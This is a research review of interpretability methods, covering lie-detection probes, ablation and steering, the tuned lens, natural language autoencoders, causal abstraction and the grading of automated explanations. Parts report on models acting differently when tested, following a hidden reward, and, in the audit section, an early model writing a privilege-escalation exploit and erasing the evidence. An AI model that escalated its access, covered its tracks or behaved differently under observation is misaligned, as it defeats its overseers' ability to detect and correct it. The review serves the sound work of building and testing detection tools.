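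Looking for statements a model knows are false, rather than for deceptive intent, makes examples easier to collect but doesn't avoid the problem. Smith and colleagues consider a model trained to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. The model might know that the answer is wrong, or training might have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying a model's beliefs is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can already detect. They verified their models' secret beliefs by keeping only replies whose written reasoning mentioned the belief. The best detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, was a language model that read this reasoning, and they attribute its performance partly to their filter.

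They also looked at whether the models acted on the belief. A model that believes the user is female should choose feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French. On new tasks of this kind, the Qwen 3.6 models acted on the trained belief about gender 78% of the time. This is better evidence than a statement of the belief, because the model has to apply the belief to a different task.

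### Belief as what the assistant says by default

Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the question of what a flat-earther persona believes by defining a model's *default belief* as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers to each question under the assistant prompt and dropped questions on which the assistant disagreed with the facts. They count anything that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it is sincere within the role, because the user receives the same false information either way.

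Whether this definition reintroduces the researchers' hypothesis depends on the claim being tested. For example, it is not circular to test whether activations under a persona prompt still contain the assistant's answer. The labels come from the model's behaviour under a different prompt, and a probe can easily fail to predict them, as most of the earlier probes did on at least one model.

The claim that the model knows it is saying something false depends on a definition that assumes a belief expressed under one prompt persists under another. Smith and colleagues question that assumption. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.17 on Gemma 4, which is a very poor result under this definition. But if Gemma, in the role of a flat-earther, represents "The earth is round" as false, the probe may be correctly detecting the belief that is active at the time. The scores can't show which reading is right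 because the labels already assume that the earlier belief persists.

The definition also requires someone to judge when a model has no incentive to lie. This is easy for a question about the Moon landing, but much harder when the model has a hidden goal or the question is whether it believes it is being tested, because the model may then have a reason to lie even in a neutral conversation.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares a truth probe with behaviour. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and used statements that are false today but that the figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an ether. They scaled the probe's output so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. To see how firmly the model held a claim, they had it assert the claim and then told it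 that many experts disagree.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. Character training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe score less than half as much. For emergent misalignment, the probe score is for false claims about historical atrocities, while the defence rate covers a wider set of claims. Either the probe misses part of what changed under character training, or the model was staying in character when it defended the claims, since the persona prompt was still in place. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe scores and behaviour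 combined, and here the two do not agree well.

Levinstein and Herrmann explain why even an accurate probe may not identify what a model believes. A forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market could do very well by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The forecasts would depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they would not be what he believes. Training likewise rewards a probe for extracting correct labels, whatever role the information plays in the model.

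On one account, a pattern of activations represents something if it carries information about that thing, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. The persona experiments test the first condition. Testing the second requires changing the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too. The experiments cannot test the third, because the researchers removed every question on which the assistant's default belief was false. Those questions would make a good held-out test. If an assistant consistently repeats a common misconception with no reason to lie, a probe that reads its beliefs should rate the misconception as true, while a probe that detects scientific acceptance should not.

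## Interventions on the activations

A tool can accurately read information from an activation even if the model never uses that information. To find out what the model uses, researchers change an activation while the model is running and observe how its behaviour changes. This seems to avoid the circularity because, although the labels may be the researcher's own, the response comes from the target model's later layers, which were not involved in the labelling.

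A researcher who intervenes on the activations still uses labels to choose what to change, and still has to interpret the response. Suppose a probe for "being tested" detects exam formatting. Adding the probe's direction to the activations might make the model answer more carefully, which is also what the researcher would expect if the direction represented being tested.

### Deleting and adding directions

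Deleting part of an activation is called ablation. If *ŵ* is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then *h* · *ŵ* measures how far the activation *h* points along it. The researcher subtracts that amount:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

The altered activation *h*′ replaces *h*, the remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher compares the output with that of a normal run.

Steering adds a direction *v* instead:

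*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength of the intervention. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model may write nonsense. Researchers therefore usually try several strengths, which gives them several chances to get the behaviour they expect.

Ablating a direction tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it. Steering tests whether the direction can change that behaviour, which it can do even if it plays no part in the model's normal computation.

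In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg introduced amnesic probing, an influential version of ablation. They deleted a property from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model performed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Decodability is Not Causality* as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the property is for the task.

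In amnesic probing, the researcher trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from the activations, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. Many later studies delete only the first probe's direction, which is quicker but makes the results much harder to interpret.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

*Refit the Probe* tested the shortcut on small networks with three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, combining rearrangements of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After a probe's direction was deleted, a new probe trained on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy in every case. In one network, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after.

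Suppose an activation stores the same answer twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the answer from the second copy just as well. The model's performance collapses if it also uses the first copy, but doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs the answer, because the activation still contained it in both cases.

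Deleting one direction reduced a network's accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, but by at most 4.9% on the other two tasks. A researcher could easily have taken these smaller drops as evidence that the networks did not use the information.

The study then deleted up to 100 directions, as in amnesic probing. On those two tasks, nine of the ten combinations of task and network design lost 78–98% of their above-chance accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. This comparison was essential because, on the bracket task, deleting 100 random directions out of 128 removed 31–64%.

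These results show that the small effects of single deletions were misleading, but they are weaker evidence that the networks needed the information. In seven of the ten combinations, some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before probes fell to chance. In one combination, a new probe was still right 86% of the time, although the network had lost 97% of its advantage over guessing. By the study's own standard, the information was still there, so the loss can't show that the network needed it. The cleanest results came from a design called Mamba-2, where new probes did little better than chance and the network lost 97–98% of its advantage.

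The tests were also easier than a search for a hidden belief. The label was the answer that the network had been trained to output, and the deletion was usually at the last layer. Deleting the answer that close to the output will usually make a network fail. In one run, however, the network still solved the task after 23 deletions, even though a new probe scored 51.4%, about chance. The answer may have survived in a form that no linear probe could read.

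*Refit the Probe* also found that a probe can be most accurate at one layer while deleting its direction does the most damage at another. In a fine-tuned version of Pythia-160M, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, but deletion did the most damage four layers earlier. In another model, deleting the probe's direction changed nothing, but this result was uninformative because the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one.

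### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

Tiwari and colleagues examined what made up a single probe direction. They told Gemma-2-9B to incorrectly label factual statements "True" or "False", and used an existing type of probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 possible components.

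The researchers ranked the components by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how much small changes to each one affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then deleted sets of 16 components, as well as the whole probe direction, and counted how many of the model's answers changed.

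| Deleted from the activations | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Components that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Components high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Components most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Components to which the model is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| Random components | 0.8% |

The components most aligned with the probe had little effect on the answers, but alignment ignores whether a component is active. The researchers then took activity into account by choosing components only by their contribution to the probe's output, and 16 of these changed almost as many answers as the whole direction. The first result is therefore a reason for caution about ranking components by alignment. The probe itself was a fairly good guide to what affected the model.

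It is less clear what the direction represents. In one test, deleting the components high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the deletion did not make the model honest. The model had been answering "True" to almost 90% of the statements, and deleting a general tendency to say "True" would produce the same pattern. A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the answer words or asking whether each statement is false.

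### Whether the tuned lens reads too early

The tuned lens has a different problem. It is trained to match the target model's final output, so training can encourage it to predict the model's answer from layers where the model has not yet computed it.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", an early activation might represent "France" and "capital" before any layer has retrieved "Paris". In training, activations representing these two concepts would usually lead to "Paris", so the lens could learn to output "Paris" as soon as it detects both. Its output would then match the model's eventual answer but be wrong about what the model had computed by that layer.

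In the main performance results, the tuned lens predicts the next token better than the older logit lens, and its outputs are closer to the model's final outputs, but a lens that used early clues would also have these advantages. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran two causal tests.

For the first, they searched for the directions that matter most to the lens. They measured the influence of a direction *v* on the lens *f* as

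*σ*(*v*; *f*) = average of *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*f*(*h*) ‖ *f*(*r*(*h*, *v*)))

where *r*(*h*, *v*) is the activation with its component along *v* set to the average value, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After finding the most influential direction, they looked for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions in the model itself and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that mattered a lot to the lens and little to the model.

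The other test checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to a change in an activation. The researchers replaced the activation's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another, randomly chosen text. They compared the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's. In Pythia 160M, the changes were more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, but they were less similar at early layers than at late ones.

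This agreement is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model also uses, but it does not show that the model has already reached the answer. A lens that used early clues would also pass both tests. If someone replaced "France" with "Germany" in an early activation, the lens would switch to "Berlin", and so would the model after its later layers had looked up the capital. Agreement is also weakest at the early layers, where premature readings are the main concern.

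Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on models that had been shown example questions with wrong answers, which led the models to answer new questions wrongly too. In three models, the accuracy of the final output fell to chance, but the lens was more accurate at a middle layer, so it was not just repeating the final output. Either these models computed the right answer in earlier layers and later layers overrode it, or the lens detected information that would normally have led to the right answer.

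In another check, the researchers recorded, for each question, the layer after which the lens's top answer stopped changing and the point in training after which the model's own answer did. Across 11 tasks, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. The lens had no information about training history, so this is a real success. But questions that models learn late may also contain fewer easy clues, and a lens that relied on those clues would then settle on its answer at a later layer.

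A more direct test would freeze a model's early layers and retrain its later layers to give a different capital for France, leaving the early activations on the prompt unchanged. If a new lens trained on the altered model then decoded the new capital from those activations, its output could not be an answer the early layers had already computed.

### Editing a model's plans and beliefs in words

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) let researchers choose an intervention by editing a sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting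 activation from the other to get a direction *Δ*. They then added it to the model's activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖

Dividing by ‖*Δ*‖ gives the direction length 1, so *α* sets the size of the change relative to the original activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier work had linked to planning.

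The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made the model more likely to write that word, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered with the difference at the formula's last token only. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

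This is stronger evidence because the edit did not introduce the word "odd" or any odd number. The model has to combine the changed information with its choice to get from a penalty for even numbers to an odd answer. Steering that only made the model more likely to write words from the edited description would not produce an odd answer.

But the user had asked for an odd number, and without the formula the model always gave one. An edit that only weakened the reward information, or made the model more obedient, could therefore have the same effect. A more informative test would let the user ask for any whole number. Weakening the reward should then produce a mixture of odd and even answers, while a believed penalty should make the model avoid even ones. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public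 interface.

Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. The direction comes from two pieces of text, so it might change the model's behaviour even if the original description was false. To test the description, a researcher could add the same direction to activations from a prompt that has no reward, where the descriptions don't mention one either. If the effect were just as large, it would not depend on whether the activations contain the reward information in the NLA's description.

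### When a map can confirm any algorithm

Some researchers use a method called causal abstraction to test whole algorithms this way. They write down the steps they think a model follows, then check whether changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

In one example, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. One possible algorithm stores only whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then names the other person. If a researcher takes this stored fact from a sentence where the giver is mentioned first and inserts it here, the algorithm outputs "Kristi". If the network uses this algorithm, it should also output "Kristi" after the same change.

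Nobody knows in advance where the network stores this fact, so researchers train a reversible map *φ* to find it. They use the map to convert two activations into new coordinates, copy some coordinates from one into the other, and convert the result back:

*h*′ = *φ*<sup>−1</sup>(*φ*(*h*) with some coordinates taken from *φ*(*h*<sub>other</sub>))

Training adjusts the map *φ* so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The algorithm therefore supplies the labels, and the map is a tool trained on the answers the researchers expect.

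Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the result can be meaningless if the map *φ* can be arbitrarily complex, because a perfect map then exists between a network and any algorithm for a task the network solves. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output can be reached from each layer. Such a map can recover the input, work out what the algorithm would answer and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the intervention succeeds because the map has computed the algorithm's answer.

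The proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In a small network with random weights, a complex map matched the algorithm after more than 80% of swaps on a task that compares two pairs of objects. On the task with names, they used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Complex maps scored almost perfectly on models with random weights and also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which could not do the task.

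These scores came from new examples, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. The map failed on a stricter split, in which the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Restricting *φ* to linear maps also helped. In the largest model, a linear map's score rose as the model learned the task, while a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. But the linear map sometimes did better than the model itself, so it may have been learning part of the task too.

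A restricted map will miss anything the model stores in a more complicated form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do store sequences this way. The lack of examples makes linear maps a reasonable first choice, but it may partly reflect which maps researchers had tried.

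More recent work shows that even linear maps can find mechanisms that are not there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) invents a grammar rule under which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". A model that has learned English does not follow this rule. But Pythia-1B has a direction that separates men from women and another that switches verbs between singular and plural. A slightly extended linear map joined the two, so that swapping the subject's gender had a strong effect on whether the model used a singular or plural verb.

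The same problem arose with a plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B represents carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. The map found two dimensions that appeared to control the carry, but deleting both lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is not conclusive, because *Refit the Probe* showed that a small loss can also mean the model has another copy of the information. The positions of unaltered activations are more informative. For real subject-verb agreement, they already lay in the region that produced the right verb, but for the carry they lay in a neutral region, and the swap moved them out of it. The model was apparently not using those two dimensions to carry.

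### What an intervention must include to count as a test

The grammar experiment suggests a control. Before trusting a map that confirms a hypothesis, a researcher can train the same kind of map on a rule the model certainly does not follow. If that rule scores as well, the original score is not evidence for the hypothesis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a similar comparison with randomised networks, since causal methods can find explanations for those too. The researcher also has to limit the map's complexity before seeing any results, because adding more complexity will usually produce a high score eventually.

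Suppose the hypothesis is again that a direction represents "I am being tested". The researcher should fix the layer, the strength and the predicted behaviour in advance, and should choose a behaviour that a direction representing exam formatting would not also produce. More careful answers would be a poor choice because either direction could produce them. A better prediction might be that a model known to cut corners on programming tasks when nobody is checking will stop doing so when the intervention is applied to an ordinary request with no sign of an exam.

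Steering with a random direction of the same length shows whether any disturbance would have had this effect, but this is a weak comparison. The researcher should also steer with a direction for the rival explanation, such as one that separates homework quizzes from casual questions. If both directions stop the model from cutting corners, the probe's direction affects behaviour but may not represent being tested. If only the probe's direction does, exam formatting becomes a much less likely explanation.

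## Grading explanations against expected answers

A probe's answer is easy to grade because it either matches a label or doesn't. Researchers usually use a language model to grade descriptions in words, and that model may make the same mistakes as the tool if both learned from the same labels.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues trained explainer models on automated descriptions and on the results of two kinds of experiment.

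### Where the explainers' answers come from

For descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions in Llama-3.1-8B, the training answers are Neuronpedia's automated labels.

In the activation patching experiments, the target model reads "Paris is the capital of" and a short list of possible answers. The researchers replace one token's activations across a block of layers with the matching activations from "Rome is the capital of". The training answer states whether the model's output changed, and to what.

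In the deletion experiments, the target model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The researchers remove the hint, run the model again and record the new answer.

Li and colleagues used two methods to grade descriptions of 1,550 directions they had held out of training. A language model judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label. Another language model, the *simulator*, used each description to predict how active the direction would be on each token of some text. The simulator score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activity, multiplied by 100. Li and colleagues also used the simulator to score descriptions of whole activations, which have no Neuronpedia labels.

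| Source of the description | Match with label | Simulator, held-out directions | Simulator, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, few weights trained | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
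| Label of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

### Outscoring the training labels

Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions scored about 45 on the simulator, slightly higher than the Neuronpedia labels, which scored 43.3. An explainer can outscore the labels it learned from if the errors in those labels are scattered. If most directions that respond to contrasts have the right label and a few have odd ones, the explainer will learn the common pattern and apply it to all of them.

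However, Li and colleagues had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels. The score is not entirely circular, because the simulator has to predict real activity, and a description unrelated to the direction would not help it do so. The high score is therefore good evidence that the descriptions contain information about when a direction is active.

A high score is weaker evidence that the descriptions mean what a reader would take them to mean. If the automated labeller had described every direction that responds to lettered answer options as "evaluation and testing", the simulator would learn that this phrase predicts activity on lettered options. An explainer that repeated the phrase would then score well but mislead researchers.

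The advantage over the labels is also only about two points, with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 on each score. A model trained on thousands of labels tends to use their most typical wording, which is also the wording the simulator handles best. Scoring the same descriptions with a simulator trained on labels from a different source would show whether this explains the difference.

Li and colleagues also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of these failures to poor Neuronpedia labels and only about 27% to real mistakes by the explainer. One direction responded to phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia labelled it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. This supports their claim that the explainer sometimes improves on its labels. But they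 checked only descriptions that disagreed with the labels, so they would have missed any case where the explainer repeated a wrong label and the judge gave it full marks.

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that depends less on the labels. The researchers trained a small adapter that lets an unchanged model describe directions from its own activations. To grade each description, they had a language model write new text from it and measured whether the text activated the direction. On Llama-3.3-70B, 70% of the texts written from the adapter's descriptions activated the direction, compared with 50% of those written from the training labels.

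This is better evidence that a tool can outperform its labels, because the score depends on the target model's response. But the adapter had six different attempts at each direction, while the basic comparison used the same label six times. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the adapter scored 59.2% and the labels scored 50.8%. Adding five paraphrases of each label raised the labels' score to 56.1%, so variety in wording could account for nearly two thirds of the gap. On a different test, in which a grader uses the description to recognise text that activates the direction, the best adapter and the labels both scored 0.722.

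Pepper and colleagues also found that about 85% of the improvement in matching the labels came from a constant vector that the adapter adds to every input. A constant cannot distinguish one direction from another, so the adapter probably got much of this improvement by learning how labels are usually written.

### Explainers built on different models

Style cannot easily explain the differences between Li and colleagues' explainers, because they all learned from the same labels. Qwen3-8B could presumably learn the style of Neuronpedia labels as well as the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, could. But its descriptions of the target's whole activations scored 21.1, while the target's own descriptions scored about 50. Llama-3-8B, whose activations are very similar to the target's, did almost as well as the target. The explainers were evidently using the activations, and a model with activations similar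 to the target's used them more successfully.

Li and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the advantage comes from the architecture, since a model already works with activations in its own format, while a different model has to learn to translate them. The results for Llama-3.1-70B partly support this. When Li and colleagues first trained a map to align Llama-3.1-70B's activations with the target model's, its simulator score on held-out directions rose from 39.5 to 45.2, matching the target model's own score. It still scored well below the target model on whole activations. Barez and colleagues conclude from a wider set of studies that privileged access is possible for some tasks but not reliable.

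The nearest-neighbour baseline tests whether the explainer has only memorised its training data. It finds the most similar training direction and repeats its label. The trained Llama explainer beat it by about 18 points with the judge and 11 with the simulator. Even when trained on only 0.8% of the data, the explainer did about as well as the baseline. It had therefore learned more than a list of labels to look up. But the baseline and the explainers all use Neuronpedia labels, so none of these comparisons would reveal a systematic error in those labels.

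### Answers that come from experiments

Activation patching avoids that problem because its training answers come from measurements. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained Qwen explainer exactly predicted the outcome 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama explainer and 5.0% for Qwen without that training.

The explainer also receives the text, however, and Li and colleagues trained another version that did not receive the inserted activation. It still scored 59.9%, so the activation added only about four points. Qwen without the activation even beat Llama with it, which means more than half of Qwen's lead doesn't depend on reading the activation. Qwen may just be better at predicting its own answers from the text. The results were similar with Llama as the target. Llama scored 45.2% without the activation, and Qwen scored 41.7% with it.

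A measured outcome is therefore a more trustworthy label than an expected answer, but researchers still need an input-only baseline to tell how the explainer arrived at its answer.

*Would this change your answer?* keeps interpretations out of the grading. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". A language model had proposed this edit and written an explanation of the error, but the evaluation ignores the explanation and uses only the measured change. An edit counts as affecting the behaviour if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not affecting it if the change is at most 15. The investigating model's expectations can still influence which edits it tries, but not the measured results.

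### Scoring without reading the explanation

Even with accurate labels, a grader can sometimes get the right answer without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines tests in which a language model reads an explanation of a classifier and predicts the classifier's output. The language model can often solve the classification task itself, so the explanation makes little difference. Replacing the class names with meaningless codes is meant to prevent this, but it rewards explanations that just reveal which code stands for which class. A baseline that revealed only the meanings of the codes beat the other explanations of the same type, although it contained no information about the classifier.

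In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found shortcuts in how researchers construct the test examples. In one common test, called fuzzing, the scorer receives a description of a direction and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In positive examples, the marked tokens strongly activate the direction, while in negative examples the direction is inactive and the marked tokens are arbitrary.

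Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 used passages of 17 tokens, cut so that the strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the positive examples. The negative examples also had more marks than the positive ones, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9. Chen wrote simple rules that use these patterns and ignore the description and the passage's words.

| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
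|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 | Say yes if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL | Predict activity in the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, where chance is 0.5, and the simulation scores are correlations. The simulation rule works because OpenAI's published data lists the five most strongly activating passages first.

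The result for the middle token is the least certain. Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from code that may differ from the version Neuronpedia used. If the marks in the negative examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880. The second rule counts the marks, so uncertainty about their positions doesn't affect it.

These results do not show that the language models used the shortcuts. GPT-4 never had access to the order of the passages in the simulation test. In the few fuzzing examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also tested whether the position of the peak changed one scorer's ranking of directions and did not find an effect. But we can learn little about a description from a fuzzing score of 0.838 if a rule that doesn't use the description can score 0.969.

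Scorers trained on such data are more likely to learn the shortcuts. Chen trained a small network to predict activity on Neuronpedia's passages, and it scored 0.526 on new directions, compared with 0.438 when trained without descriptions. Li and colleagues' simulator learned from a different collection of text, so it may not have this problem, but training a copy without descriptions would be a useful check.

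Chen proves that a rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy of at most

½(1 + *TV*)

where *TV* measures how much the pattern of marks differs between positive and negative examples. It is 0 if the patterns have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Drawing the marks for both kinds of example from the same distribution would therefore limit any such rule to chance. Chen did not build a fuzzing test of this kind, but did build simulation tests from passages cut at random points. On these, a commercial scorer reached 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions.

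*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variation in automated interpretability scores.

### Reproducing what experts found

Some researchers grade explanations against ones written by human experts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that studies circuits, the sets of components a model uses for a particular task. For each of six published circuit analyses, they told the agent which components were involved but not what they did. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments, described each component and grouped those with similar roles. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the experts'.

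The agent seemed competitive with the experts, though it did not fully reproduce their findings. A simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments, also seemed competitive. Comparing only the final descriptions gives the agent no credit for testing its ideas.

Parts of the answer key were also doubtful. Experts had described one component of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that mainly attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may be more consistent on the task the experts studied, but the agent's own experiments did not reliably show the pattern either. An agent that accurately reported the head's behavior could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

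A more serious problem is that Claude may have learned the expected answers in training. When the researchers asked it about the best-known of the six circuits, it listed the components and their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the analysis. Claude never said during the experiments that it recognised the task, and its descriptions mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For another circuit, it said it did not know the published findings but guessed a broadly similar mechanism. Agreement with the experts can therefore come from memory or a good guess, and a judge that recalls the same paper is unlikely to detect this.

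To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly rearranged ones. Performance on the best-known circuit fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's success. With less noise, performance barely changed, either because the agent could still find the pattern in the data or because its memory made up for what was missing. An unpublished circuit would be a cleaner test.

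Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that does not need the experts' answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (*KQ*) and another that determines what it copies (*OV*). The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

½(√JSD<sub>*KQ*</sub> + √JSD<sub>*OV*</sub>)

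where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's predictions. They then score each grouping by whether heads are closer to their own group than to the others, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across five circuits, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, so its groupings were better than random but usually worse than the experts'. The target model's behaviour determines these distances, so the test needs no judge or answer key. But an agent that remembers which heads belong together would still do well. The test also checks only the groupings, so a correct group would get the same score whether its description was right or completely wrong.

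### When people see the machine's answer first

Human graders can also be influenced by the explanations they are supposed to check. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people find faulty descriptions of sparse autoencoder directions. The system shows them text that activates a direction, along with descriptions from three language models and the points on which those descriptions agree.

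Three interpretability researchers tried it. Two usually looked at the text first and formed their own idea of the pattern. The third read the machine consensus first and later overrode three of their own labels. For one direction, the consensus was "missing". The researcher looked for that idea in the text, found few matches and marked the descriptions as inadequate. They then looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and decided the descriptions were right.

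Kim and colleagues attribute the changes to anchoring, in which the first information someone receives influences their judgment too much. In this example, it seems to have made the researcher search too narrowly and reject a good description, rather than accept a false one. The evidence is slight, since it comes from three labels by one person and the order was not randomized. Still, showing graders the text before the machine's descriptions takes almost no extra effort, and Kim and colleagues recommend that systems enforce this order.

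## Audits of production models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew what the tool was supposed to find, because they had planted the answer or could look it up. Developers also use trained tools before releasing a model, to investigate behaviour that nobody planned. Bazzani and Mossing say that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are now common in these audits. In one example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That may well be correct, but someone who had read only the transcript might have said the same.

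### A model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In February 2026, Anthropic described one case in the model's system card, a report that developers publish with a new model. A user wrote in English that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The interpretability tool's description already mentioned Russian at the word "next", well before "vodka". At "sitting", it suggested that the user was writing broken English, probably translated from Russian.

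The system card calls the tool an activation oracle, but the tool wrote free-form descriptions instead of answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the case as an NLA result. They examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions named the language of the reply long before the model used it, and almost never named other foreign languages. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

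The researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data. Perhaps someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

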